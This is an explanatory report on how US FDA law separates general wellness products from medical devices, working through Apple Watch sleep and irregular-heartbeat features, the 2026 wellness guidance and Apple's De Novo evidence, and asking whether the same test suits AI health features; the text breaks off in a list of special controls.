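# The FDA line between wellness products and medical devices as a template for regulating AI health features

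## How US law decides what counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Scanners and pacemakers are devices under the law, but software can be one too, as can a single feature of a product that people buy for other reasons. Device makers must follow federal rules on manufacturing, labeling and reporting injuries. Many devices must also go through premarket review, in which the FDA examines evidence before the maker may sell the device. Low-risk products that only support a healthy lifestyle, which the FDA calls general wellness products, face almost none of these requirements.

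The Apple Watch has features on both sides of that boundary. Since September 2025 it has given its wearer a sleep score out of 100, based on the estimated length of sleep (up to 50 points), a consistent bedtime (30) and few interruptions (20). The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reported in *Apple Watch Series 11 offers new sleep features* that Apple developed and tested the scoring method on more than five million nights of data. Apple did not need the FDA's permission to release the score. Dr Bianchi of Apple told the news site SAYS, for *Apple's New Sleep Score Tells You If You're Sleeping Well Or Not*, that the score belongs to a "wellness space" and involves no medical claim, whereas the company's sleep apnea and hypertension notifications go through regulatory review. The same watch can warn its wearer of a possible irregular heartbeat, a feature the FDA (2018) reviewed as a medical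 device before Apple could sell it.

The heartbeat feature senses the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). A light on the back of the watch shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much returns, which varies with each surge of blood. Software then checks the timing of the pulses for signs of atrial fibrillation (AFib), a common disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly. Blood can pool and clot there, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke.

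Much health software of this kind contains a learned model, whose rules come from training instead of being written by hand. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the parameters, until the model's outputs match examples with known answers. Apple (2025) trained the watch's sleep stage classifier on reference recordings of people asleep in laboratories and at home. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until the maker issues a new version. A continuously learning model's parameters keep changing after release, so it may come to behave differently from the version its maker tested.

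US law classifies the two watch features by what Apple claims about them and how much harm they could do. Could the same criteria be used to classify AI health features, including a chatbot that will discuss any symptom a person types in? The FDA is still considering the question, and in August 2026 it asked for public comment on how it should regulate medical devices built on generative AI (FDA, 2026).

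### The definition and the maker's intent

Section 201(h)(1) of the Act covers instruments, machines, implants, test reagents and similar objects, including their parts and accessories. Such an object is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. An object recognized in the official pharmacopeias also qualifies, though this matters little for software. The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body or that the body must metabolize for them to work. A sentence that Congress added in 2016 also excludes some software.

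The clause on bodily structure and function is very broad because it doesn't mention disease. Read literally, it could cover an exercise bike. This helps explain why the FDA needs a policy of leaving harmless products alone. *General Wellness* (2026), the current version of that policy, includes exercise equipment among the products it lists.

Both clauses depend on intent. If one company sells an optical pulse sensor to help runners pace themselves and another sells the identical sensor to find heart disease, the law may treat only the second as a device.

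The FDA explains how it establishes intent in 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021). The agency considers the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. "Objective" means that the agency infers intent from evidence and need not prove what anyone privately had in mind. The evidence may be the company's statements, such as labeling claims, advertisements and spoken remarks. It may also be the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

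A disclaimer therefore does not settle whether a product is a medical device. The law firm Sidley, in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), lists material that can count against a company, including directions to its sales force, internal documents and even claims it never made public. The words "design or composition", added to the regulation in 2021, matter for software. If a program's only output is the probability that its user has a particular disease, its maker will struggle to argue that it is not diagnostic, regardless of what the advertisements leave out.

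If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, the FDA may also treat that knowledge as evidence of intent. But if the agency has already authorized a device or exempted it from premarket notification, it will not infer a new intended use solely from the company's knowledge that health care providers use the device for that purpose. The wording of this limit covers only use by providers and only authorized or exempt devices. It does not expressly protect the seller of an unreviewed wellness product whose customers have begun to rely on it medically, though the regulation does not require the FDA to pursue such a seller.

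Even with all this evidence, the maker still has considerable control because it writes most of the claims. *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*, by Simon, Shachar and Cohen, studies how firms work close to the boundary.

### Classes and controls

The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* divides all devices into three classes. The goal for every class is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, but the classes differ in how much regulation it takes to reach that goal.

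Class I devices need only general controls, the baseline duties and powers that apply to all devices unless the FDA grants an exemption. Makers register their factories, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report injuries, and the agency can order recalls or ban a device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives the example of the manual toothbrush, a device whose own regulation exempts it from some of the general controls.

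A Class II device needs more than the general controls that apply to all devices, and enough is known about it for the FDA to write special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. Special controls can include performance standards, particular labeling, patient registries or surveillance after sale. For heartbeat notifications, the FDA's requirements include clinical testing of the detection algorithm and tests of whether users understand when to seek medical care.

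A device belongs in Class III if the available information does not show that general and special controls would suffice, and if the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The FDA summarizes the three classes as low to moderate, moderate to high, and high risk. But the statutory test also depends on what is known about the device, so a device can be placed in Class III because nobody can yet specify the controls that would make it acceptable.

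A product's intended use, as stated by its maker, helps determine whether it is a device and then sets the terms on which the FDA evaluates it. The law requires the agency to judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the people the maker intends it for, under the conditions of use in the labeling, weighing probable benefit against probable risk. Apple's heartbeat feature is not meant for people under 22 or people already diagnosed with AFib, so the FDA weighed its benefits and risks for everyone else.

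### Three routes to market

A maker whose device resembles one already on sale normally uses a 510(k), named after a section of the Act. Unless the device is exempt, the maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing it (Norden and Rosecrans, 2022). The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device that is already legally sold. A 510(k) is an organized file rather than a form, and single sections can run to 50 pages or more, according to the FDA's *Content of a 510(k)*. If the agency agrees that the devices are substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new one. Lawyers distinguish "clears" from "approves" because clearance rests on similarity to an earlier product.

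The law automatically puts a new kind of device in Class III, even if its risks are modest, because it has no existing equivalent. Through De Novo classification, the maker can ask the FDA to move the device to a lower class based on its actual risk. The maker can apply after a failed 510(k), or directly if it concludes that no equivalent exists. It must persuade the agency that general controls, alone or with special controls, can provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to decide.

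A De Novo grant lets a company sell its device and creates a regulatory category with a name, a class and any special controls. Later makers can use that device as the comparison in a 510(k). Apple's heartbeat feature took the De Novo route. The first company has to help establish what good evidence looks like, and its competitors use that standard as their starting point.

Premarket approval, the most demanding route, applies to devices that remain in Class III. The maker must prove that its own device is safe and effective and cannot rely on its similarity to one already on the market. To establish effectiveness, the law ordinarily requires well-controlled investigations, including clinical studies where appropriate, but the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence. The agency must also consider whether controls after sale could reduce the data it requires beforehand.

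### What Congress removed in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, removed several kinds of software from the device definition. Section 520(o) lists the exclusions, which include software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, and the storage and display of test results, along with some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Section 520(o)(1)(B) excludes lifestyle software if the maker intends the function "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and the function is "unrelated to" diagnosing a disease or other condition, or to preventing, treating, mitigating or curing one.

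The FDA reads "unrelated to" strictly. Its *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) states that software for weight management, fitness, relaxation or sleep management is not a device as long as its claims are unrelated to disease. An app that plays music to help people manage stress qualifies for this exclusion. But many wellness products make milder health claims, for example that tracking sleep and exercise may help a person live well with anxiety. The FDA treats that claim as related to disease, so the exclusion does not cover such an app, even if it is harmless.

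Congress also applied the exclusion to each software function separately, regardless of what machine the function runs on or what else the product does. If a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA may not regulate the non-device software as a device. It may only consider how that software affects the functions it does regulate. A sleep score and a heartbeat notification on the same watch can therefore have different legal status.

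### Exclusion and enforcement discretion

The FDA mostly left lifestyle apps alone even before it applied the Cures Act. It listed calorie counters, sleep trackers for healthy people and "brain age" games as apps under "enforcement discretion", meaning that the rules might apply but the agency chose not to enforce them. After the Act, it moved these apps to a list of things that are not devices. Users would have noticed no difference, but the change mattered a lot to makers because their freedom no longer depended on that choice.

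An exclusion binds the FDA, but Congress gave the agency a procedure for bringing some excluded software back under its authority. The FDA must find that use of the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish a proposed order with its evidence, and take comments for at least 30 days before making the order final. The FDA has given conflicting accounts of which software this power covers. In a footnote to the 2019 guidance, it included lifestyle software. In the preamble to a later rule, *Medical Devices; Medical Device Classification Regulations* (2021), it limited the power to software for patient records, data display and clinicians' decision support. If the later account is right, lifestyle software that keeps to its claims remains excluded unless it meets the criteria for Class III, where Congress preserved the agency's authority.

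Enforcement discretion is much weaker protection. Under the 2026 wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet the device definition or, if they do, whether their makers follow the device rules. But the policy is guidance, which does not bind the agency, and the underlying requirements remain in force. A product can also fall under the policy without anyone having shown that it is safe or effective.

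Hardware gets only this weaker protection, because section 520(o) removes only "a software function" from the definition of a device. The FDA accepts that many wellness sensors fall outside the definition. But if a sensor does meet it, its maker has no exclusion and relies on the agency's choice not to enforce. Section 520(o) can therefore exclude the program that calculates a sleep score but not the sensor that supplies its data.

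| Product or function | Legal position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep-tracking software with no link to disease | Excluded from the device definition | A new law, a disease claim by the maker, or a finding that the software meets the Class III criteria |
| Software that tracks sleep to help people live well with anxiety | Device under enforcement discretion | A change in FDA policy |
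| Wellness sensor that meets the device definition | Device under enforcement discretion | A change in FDA policy |
| Heartbeat notification | Class II device | A formal reclassification |

The last two entries in the right-hand column require very different amounts of effort. To move a device from one class to another, the FDA must publish a proposed order with the scientific evidence, convene an expert panel and consider public comments. But it revised the wellness policy in January 2026 with no formal comment period, as the law firm Covington pointed out. In mid-2025 the agency considered products that estimate blood pressure to be medical devices. Under the revised policy some of them can qualify as wellness products, although Congress had not changed the statute.

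## The general wellness test, step by step

A company that wants to sell a sleep tracker without FDA review applies the wellness test itself, comparing its planned claims and hardware with the FDA's guidance of January 6, 2026. It files nothing and receives no ruling. The FDA says only that a product that satisfies every question is "likely" a general wellness product, and tells the maker to check that answer against the factors and examples in the rest of the guidance.

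The test has two factors. The maker must intend the product only for general wellness use, and the product must present a low risk to the safety of users and other people. A wristband sold for diagnosing obesity fails the first factor, even if it is harmless. A sunlamp for tanning fails the second because ultraviolet light raises the risk of skin cancer.

The core of the test dates from July 2016, when the FDA published the first final version of the guidance with the same two factors, kinds of acceptable claim and risk criteria. The Cures Act became law less than five months later, and the September 2019 version mainly updated the guidance to match it. For example, an app that plays music to "soothe and relax" was listed in 2016 as a "mobile application" among low-risk wellness devices, but in 2019 as a "software function" that is not a device function. The 2026 version keeps the 2019 questions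 word for word and adds material on wearable sensors.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the new version at the Consumer Electronics Show as part of a drive to cut red tape. But "the law itself has not changed," Amanda Johnston of the firm Gardner Law said in MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what's next*. The law firm Honigman, in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, also found that the new version added some flexibility but was not a wholesale revision.

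### Questions A1 to A3

Three questions determine whether a product meets the two factors. Question A1 is whether the maker's claims concern only general health, with no reference to a disease or condition. The FDA lists seven acceptable subjects: weight management, physical fitness, relaxation or stress management, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep management and sexual function. A maker may claim that a product improves concentration, tones muscle or enhances the flow of qi "energy", but not that it treats obesity, an anxiety disorder or erectile dysfunction. The qi example suggests that A1 has little to do with evidence. The FDA is sorting claims by subject here, so a baseless claim about relaxation can still qualify.

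A maker that answers yes to A1 goes straight to the risk question, A3. A maker that mentions a disease must first get through A2, which has two parts:

- The claim must concern healthy lifestyle choices, and it must be "well understood and accepted" that such choices may matter for the disease. The FDA looks for support in peer-reviewed publications or in official statements from bodies such as the American Heart Association.
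- The maker must express the link in one of two forms of words. The product "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease, or it "may help living well with" it.

The maker of an activity tracker can therefore say that exercise, combined with other healthy habits, "may help to reduce the risk of" high blood pressure. A stronger verb can disqualify a product. Simon and colleagues point out that diet software that qualifies under A2 would not qualify if its maker claimed that it helps "prevent diabetes and high blood pressure". If a product fails either part of A2, the wellness policy doesn't apply, and the ordinary definition determines whether the product is a device.

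Step A3 is to decide whether the product is low risk. A product fails if it pierces the skin or mucous membranes, is an implant, or uses a technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA gives lasers and radiation as examples. A neurostimulator that claims to improve memory fails because of the electrical stimulation, although improving memory is an acceptable claim under A1.

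In answering A3, the maker should also consider whether the FDA "actively regulates products of the same type". One example in the guidance is external penile rigidity devices. They stay outside the body and relate to sexual function, one of the seven wellness subjects, but they don't count as low risk because a Class II regulation already covers them, with special controls against tissue injury and infection. The FDA doesn't require premarket notification for these devices, so a product can be too risky for the wellness policy and still go on sale without review.

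### New conditions for sensors

Before 2026, a sensor's regulatory status depended heavily on what it measured. The FDA accepted blood oxygen as a wellness measurement but required clearance for blood pressure monitors and for continuous glucose monitors, even those sold for wellness, according to Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026). The 2026 guidance covers any product that uses non-invasive sensing, for example with light, to estimate values such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats).

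The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) contains a summary of the conditions for such a product. There are six:

1. The maker intends it for general wellness use.
2. It is low risk, as in A3.
3. The maker does not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease or condition.
4. The maker does not intend it to substitute for a device that the FDA has authorized, cleared or approved.
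5. It has no claims, functions or outputs that prompt or guide specific clinical action.
6. It shows no values that mimic those used in clinics, unless the maker has validated them.

Much of this restates A1 and A3 for sensors. The condition on validated values is a new kind of requirement, because it is the only one that requires a wellness product to be accurate even if the product mentions no disease. The FDA did not define "validated", which matters most for blood pressure.

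The guidance also describes features that disqualify a sensor product, and Covington lists five besides unvalidated values. The maker may not present the product as equivalent to a cleared device or as a replacement for one. This rules out phrases such as "medical grade" and "clinical accuracy", so a company that has validated a blood pressure reading will have trouble telling customers about it. The product may not prompt or guide clinical action, including through alerts or alarms. It may not give treatment guidance. It may not measure or report values for a medical purpose, such as screening, diagnosis or managing a disease. And it may not refer to specific diseases, clinical conditions or diagnostic thresholds.

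The ban on alerts has an exception. A wellness product may tell its user that "evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful" when a reading falls outside the ranges appropriate for wellness use. The FDA attached four limits to this notification:

- It names no disease or condition.
- It does not call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
- It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
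- It is not part of ongoing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease.

Under these limits, a maker can tell users little about their results. Claire Davies of the law firm Polsinelli told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not defined which ranges are appropriate for wellness use. Scott Danzis of Covington wondered what a user would make of the result: "you should talk to your doctor, about what?"

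Examples in the guidance show how the conditions combine. A pulse oximeter for hikers passes because its maker's claim is about exercise and the light it shines through the skin is harmless. The equivalent example in 2016 and 2019 was a product that monitored hikers' pulse rate. A wristband that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure also passes if the maker has validated the blood pressure values.

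The third example is a wearable that estimates blood glucose with microneedles, so that users can see how they respond to different foods. Its claims meet the test, and its maker warns people with diabetes or prediabetes not to use it. The product still fails because the needles pierce the outer layer of the skin. The fourth example, a wearable for elite athletes, estimates electrolyte balance, lactate and hemoglobin without piercing the skin, and its labeling restricts it to exercise and fitness. It passes if its values are valid.

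The FDA added a warning to the wristband example. The product would lose its wellness status if claims about "any of the product's functionality" implied medical use. Read literally, the warning means that one medical claim would disqualify the whole wristband. This is in tension with Congress's rule that the FDA must judge each software function separately.

Makary said the January documents would promote innovation with AI, but the wellness guidance does not specifically address AI. Covington suggests the revisions may help AI tools indirectly. If a sensor's readings can be wellness information, the case is stronger that software interpreting those readings for a wellness purpose is a wellness product too. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers and consumers still can't always tell when the policy covers AI analysis of data from a wearable.

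### One output in three wordings

Suppose that a wristband reads its wearer's pulse optically overnight, and an algorithm produces a number for how irregular the intervals between beats were. The company has finished the algorithm but hasn't decided what to show the user. It is considering three messages:

- A recovery score: "Recovery 58 out of 100. Consider an easy day."
- A usual-range notice: "Your pulse pattern was outside your usual range. An evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful."
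- An AFib warning: "Your pulse shows signs of possible atrial fibrillation."

| Message | A1: only general health? | A2: accepted lifestyle claim? | A3: low risk? | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery score | Yes | Not needed | Probably yes | A1 |
| Usual-range notice | Yes, on its wording | Not needed | Unclear | A3, on "products of the same type" |
| AFib warning | No | No | Not reached | A2 |

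The AFib warning is the easy case. It names a disease, so the company must answer no to A1 and go to A2. The warning fails both parts of A2 because it promotes no lifestyle choice and "signs of possible" is not one of the two permitted wordings. The company could add that the band encourages exercise, which may help reduce the risk of heart disease. That claim would be fine for the exercise feature but would not change the result for the warning. Since the wellness policy does not cover the warning, the device definition applies, and a product meant to find signs of a disease is a device. The company never reaches A3, so the warning fails before anyone considers how often it is wrong or what happens when it is.

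The recovery score passes A1 because it is about fitness. Under the guidance, a wellness product may estimate heart rate variability, and a score out of 100 doesn't mimic a number that doctors use, so the company probably doesn't have to validate the score. The optical sensor raises no problem under A3.

The company could still fail the test on intent, which the FDA may infer from the product's design. If the score combines irregularity with sleep and resting pulse, "recovery" is a fair description. If the score falls only when the rhythm resembles AFib, the company has built an AFib detector under another name, and the FDA could say so. But the agency doesn't plan to examine low-risk wellness products, so it may never find out how the score works.

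The usual-range notice is much harder to classify. It was obviously written with the four limits in mind. It names no disease, avoids the word "abnormal", and compares the user with their own history instead of a clinical threshold. If the band sends it once and doesn't keep monitoring the problem, it appears to satisfy all four. But a product is not allowed to measure values for screening, and it is hard to see another reason to send someone to a doctor about the pattern of their pulse.

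The next question is whether the usual-range notice is the same type of product as the heartbeat notifications that the FDA regulates in Class II. If "type" means what the product does, then it is, because both take the same signal, look for the same irregularity and send the user to a doctor. If "type" includes what the maker claims, the company can reply that the Class II feature looks for AFib and its own does not.

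The guidance supports both readings. The wristband with a blood pressure reading favors the company. The FDA has long regulated blood pressure monitors but accepts this one as a wellness product, so measuring the same thing as a regulated device can't be enough to make a product the same type. The penile rigidity devices support the opposite reading, because an acceptable wellness subject didn't protect them once a regulation covered what they do. The FDA asks makers only to "consider" the question and doesn't explain how much weight it carries.

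The set of regulated device types is also growing. In September 2026 the FDA placed AI software that flags possible cardiovascular conditions in Class II (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). Each such decision gives wellness companies another type to compare their products with. On balance, a cautious company would probably ask the FDA before releasing the usual-range notice, while a bolder one would probably release it without asking.

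None of the three questions concerns how the algorithm works, so a large learned model and a ten-line formula receive the same classification if their makers build them into the same hardware and make the same claims.

### How far a change of wording can go

The band is invented, but companies face the same choice with real products. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Navigating FDA and FTC regulation of consumer health and wellness devices* (2024), advises that a claim to "take vital signs" may bring regulation while a claim to "track vital signs" may not, depending on the device's features. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* describes a case with higher stakes, in which a company has a home monitor that listens for changes in speech that could indicate cognitive decline. The company could present the monitor as merely tracking speech patterns for "awareness of mental acuity", which is one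 of the seven wellness subjects. A family relying on the monitor would then have no reasonable assurance that it detects decline.

Disclaimers work similarly. Simon and colleagues describe a Fitbit feature that reports blood oxygen, with a disclaimer that nobody should rely on it for any medical purpose. Fitbit also obtained 510(k) clearance for an electrocardiogram feature on its watch, so it was selling both a wellness feature and a medical device at the same time.

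Companies sometimes change a product after the FDA objects. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency closed its warning letter to the wearable company WHOOP in June 2026, after WHOOP changed its blood pressure feature.

The test depends on more than the maker's words. The microneedle sensor fails whatever its maker claims, and an output that is plainly a diagnosis is hard to present as anything else. But many outputs of health software are numbers with no fixed meaning, so the maker has a lot of freedom in how to describe them. A maker can honestly present a measure of irregular pulse as a sign of fatigue, illness or both.

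### Physical hazards and wrong information

Two products for athletes show what the FDA means by "low risk". Both give information about lactate, which builds up in the blood during hard exercise. One estimates lactate with an optical sensor and qualifies as low risk. The other requires a blood sample from a vein. It may well be more accurate, but the FDA says it is not low risk, because the needle pierces the skin and could transmit infection.

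Wrong information can hurt people too. A false alarm may send a healthy person for tests, and a falsely reassuring score may keep a sick person from seeking care. In its example of software that records workouts, the FDA notes that such monitoring presents risks "such as inaccuracy", but concludes that without disease claims the technology poses no safety risk that calls for specific controls. The test therefore accounts for harm from wrong information mainly through the maker's claims. A3 could in principle cover this harm, since a misleading algorithm is a "technology that may pose a risk", but every example the FDA gives of a product that isn't low risk involves a physical hazard.

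An inaccurate step count does little damage because nobody stakes their health on it, whereas an inaccurate cancer test does a lot because its maker has told people they can rely on it. If people rely on products roughly as makers invite them to, the FDA can control the harm by controlling what makers say their products are for.

The test is also cheap to run, because a company needs only a draft of its advertising and a description of its hardware. A test that decides who must produce evidence can't require much evidence itself. If this one depended on whether users would misunderstand a recovery score, a company would have to pay for a user study just to learn whether it needed review.

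Simon and colleagues argue that lower costs let firms try products that may fail, and that small firms gain most, because Apple or Google can absorb the cost of review and a startup often can't. A firm may also use the wellness market as a testing ground. Happify began with a mental health wellness app, built up users and data, and later launched a prescription product for depression and anxiety. Simon and colleagues accept that this approach has drawbacks for patient safety, but they want any new regulation to leave substantial room for unregulated product development.

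Some physicians support light regulation. Jorge Nieva told Pratt (2026), in *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*, that he saw no need for the federal government to regulate fitness trackers or apps that help people relax or sleep. Thomas Kingsley, who directs applied AI at UCLA Health, argued in MDLinx's *Why the FDA's new digital health guidance has physicians on edge* that a clearer category of low-risk products helps both developers and consumers. In the same article, another physician, David Cutler, objected that "low-risk" remains open to interpretation. The usual-range notice supports his objection, though it is clear enough that a sleep score or a step counter is low-risk.

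Zuckerman, in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, told the FDA that it lacks the resources to regulate every AI chatbot and wellness device, before or after sale. She also thought the distinction between wellness products and medical devices was a poor fit for mental health, where ordinary trouble with coping can turn unpredictably into a need for professional help. A user can therefore be in danger even when a product's wellness claim is honest.

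The main dispute is over whether people treat a product as its maker describes it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that they do. In a JAMA essay that Henry summarized in *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, Whyte argued that continuous streams of personal data "can create an impression of clinical precision", which may cause needless anxiety or false reassurance. He compared wellness technology with dietary supplements. Since 1994 US law has let supplement makers claim, for instance, that a pill improves memory, without meeting the standard of proof for drugs. They must print a disclaimer, but Whyte cited studies suggesting that consumers may still assume the claims have been validated more than they have.

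Pulse oximeters are a closer comparison. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people used them to track their blood oxygen, and many of those on sale had no FDA clearance. Priyanka Shah of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, told MedTech Dive that a maker can simply label an oximeter for sports or recreation to avoid the regulatory pathway. People frightened by a respiratory infection presumably paid little attention to that label. The example shows that the FDA's reasoning can fail when people start using a product differently but the maker's claims stay the same, though it doesn't show how many people were harmed.

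*General Wellness or Medical Device?* (Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in the new guidance, including "informational and behavioral safety risks" and inconsistencies in how it separates wellness from medical use. The permitted notification may well be one such inconsistency, because it lets a product with no medical purpose recommend a medical evaluation.

It also gives companies an incentive to write vague messages. A message that explains what the algorithm found and why it matters is a medical claim and needs review, while a vaguer message from the same algorithm may not. The usual-range notice, if it counts as wellness, could go to the same people with less explanation and without the tests of user understanding that the FDA requires for heartbeat notifications. The technology reviewer Boxall (2026), in *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't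 trust them*, complained that Google's tracking features can sometimes do more harm than good and can be useless when talking to a professional. That is one user's experience, but vague wording would make such conversations harder.

Whyte wants the FDA to look at a product's practical function as well as its stated claims. He would expect more validation and transparency from products that "generate individualized physiological insights" or provide "algorithmic assessments". This would cover a recovery score that actually detects AFib, but also Apple's sleep score and nearly everything else a modern wearable does. Where Congress has excluded lifestyle software from the device definition, the FDA probably couldn't impose such requirements without a new law.

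## How irregular heartbeat notifications became a Class II device

In 2020 the FDA released part of its file on Apple's heartbeat notification (request DEN180042) under the Freedom of Information Act. The file contains the rule for sending a notification, much of a study Apple ran to support its request, and the order that created a new type of Class II device.

### How the watch decides to notify its wearer

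The watch takes tachograms, which are short recordings of the intervals between pulses, only when its wearer is still, because movement interferes with the measurement. At the time of Apple's study, the watch was already taking one every two to four hours to calculate heart rate variability, and the study app analyzed the same recordings. One recording could therefore supply both a medical warning and a fitness number of a kind that the FDA's wellness policy now allows.

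A first algorithm labels each tachogram "irregular" or "not AF". A second, the confirmation cycle, decides whether to notify the wearer:

1. The app checks a tachogram every two to four hours. As long as the label is "not AF", nothing changes.
2. After an irregular tachogram, the app asks for more as often as the watch can supply them, at least 15 minutes apart.
3. If five out of six consecutive tachograms, counting the first, are irregular within 48 hours, the app notifies the wearer.
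4. If two tachograms are "not AF" before that happens, the app returns to its usual schedule and the irregular ones no longer count.

The repetition can prevent many false alarms. Let p be the chance that the first algorithm labels any one recording irregular, and assume the recordings are independent. Once the cycle has begun, a notification follows if the next four recordings are all labeled irregular, which has probability p⁴, or if exactly one of those four is labeled normal and the fifth is labeled irregular, which has probability 4p⁴(1 − p). The total is p⁴(5 − 4p). If the algorithm mislabels one in ten recordings from a healthy person, a cycle that starts by mistake leads to a notification about once in 2,200 times. If it correctly labels nine in ten recordings from someone in continuous AFib, the cycle leads to a notification 92% of the time.

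Recordings from the same person are not independent. Someone with frequent extra heartbeats may produce irregular tachograms all evening, and requiring more of them won't prevent a false notification. Five recordings at least 15 minutes apart also span at least an hour, so an episode of AFib shorter than that cannot trigger a notification by itself.

### The request and the study behind it

Apple's evidence came from the Apple Heart Study, a large, unfinished trial of notifications in watch owners that had begun on November 30, 2017. In April 2018, Apple wrote a plan to analyze some of the data early and submit it to the FDA. On June 22, it revised the plan and closed enrollment for this "sub-study". The sub-study report is dated August 7. The FDA received the De Novo request on August 9 and granted it on September 11, taking 33 of the 120 days the statute allows.

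Commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said the agency "worked closely with the company as they developed and tested" the software, according to RAPS's *Apple Sets the Stage for FDA Regulation on Two*. The two sides had probably settled many questions about the evidence before the 33 days began, which makes the speed less surprising.

Participants were US residents aged 22 or over with an iPhone and an Apple Watch. The study excluded anyone who reported a diagnosis of AFib or of atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder, and anyone taking drugs that prevent blood clots. When the app notified a participant, a doctor spoke with them by phone or video and, unless it was an emergency, arranged for them to receive an ePatch, an electrocardiogram (ECG) monitor that sticks to the chest. The patch recorded the heart's electrical activity for up to seven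 days.

The participants kept wearing their watches along with the patch. The app kept generating notifications that week but stored them without showing them, so Apple could compare each one with the ECG from the same moment. Two specialists read each ECG strip without knowing how the watch had labeled the pulse, and a third settled disagreements. They counted atrial flutter as AFib because doctors treat the two alike. The readers worked through BioTelemetry, which supplied the patches. Blinding them reduced the risk of bias, but Apple, which had a large stake in the result, wrote the analysis plan and oversaw their work.

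The main measure was the positive predictive value of single tachograms, meaning the share of irregular tachograms that were recorded while the patch showed AFib. Apple set a minimum for this figure. In the released file, the FDA redacted the minimum and most of the results, including the figure for single tachograms, as confidential. The predictive value of notifications was only a secondary measure with no minimum, although wearers see the notifications and not the tachograms.

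The results for notifications are public in Apple's *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature Instructions for Use*, which cover 226 people who had received one notification and then wore a patch:

| What Apple counted | Result |
|---|---|
| People whose patch found AFib at any time | 94 of 226 (41.6%) |
| People notified again during patch wear whose ECG showed AFib at the time | 45 of 57 (78.9%) |
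| Notifications during patch wear that matched AFib on the ECG | 322 of 370 (87.0%) |

The second figure is closest to what a user wants to know, the chance that an alert is right. Because it is based on 57 people, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 67% to 88%. The third figure is higher partly because people who spend much of the week in AFib can each generate many correct notifications. The first figure doesn't mean that 58% of the original alerts were false, since AFib comes and goes and the patch arrived some time after the alert.

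Of the 48 notifications that did not match AFib, 47 came during another abnormal rhythm and one during a normal rhythm. This is roughly what one would expect, because the confirmation cycle filters out random errors but not other rhythm disorders that persist. Some of these alerts may still have been useful, because a doctor might want to know about the other disorder.

The study provides much weaker evidence on how much AFib the feature misses. Of the 94 people whose patches found AFib, at least 49 got no matching notification that week. Some of their episodes were probably too short for the feature's cycle of checks to catch. The sub-study could not measure how many cases the feature misses among watch owners in general, because everyone in the analysis had already triggered a notification once.

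The participants were not very diverse. The report's demographic figures cover 269 people, presumably because others had no usable patch data. Of these, 239 were white, seven were Black and four were Asian. The feature reads light that returns through the skin, and seven Black participants are far too few to establish that it works equally well on darker skin. Apple reported no serious adverse effects from the device.

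### The risks and the five special controls

The FDA identified four risks and listed the measures that would reduce each one:

| Risk | Clinical testing | Software checks | Non-clinical testing | User testing | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poor pulse signal hides an irregular rhythm | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| The user misunderstands the result or relies on it too much | | | | Yes | Yes |
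| The feature misses an irregular rhythm and delays care | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| A false alarm leads to unnecessary procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |

All four risks come from missing, wrong or misunderstood information. Under the second risk, the FDA was concerned that people might ignore a fluttering chest or lightheadedness because the watch had not alerted them, and that heart patients might stop or change their treatment. The wellness test addresses such harm mostly through the maker's claims, but once those claims make a product subject to the device rules, the FDA requires evidence about that harm.

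The measures in the table became the special controls of 21 CFR 870.2790, the regulation for this type of device. Each would catch a different kind of failure:

1. **Clinical testing** must establish how well the detection algorithm performs under the expected conditions of use. An algorithm may do well on clean laboratory recordings and badly on the wrists of people going about their day.
2. **Software verification, validation and hazard analysis** would catch programming faults, for example a confirmation cycle that fails to reset after two normal recordings. The maker must also document the algorithm and its inputs and outputs.
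3. **Non-clinical testing** must demonstrate that the device can tell whether the pulse signal is good enough to use. Without this check, a loose strap might look like an irregular heart.
4. **User testing** must demonstrate that people can operate the feature from its labeling alone, interpret the result correctly and understand when to seek medical care. An accurate algorithm would fail here if users took silence as an all-clear.
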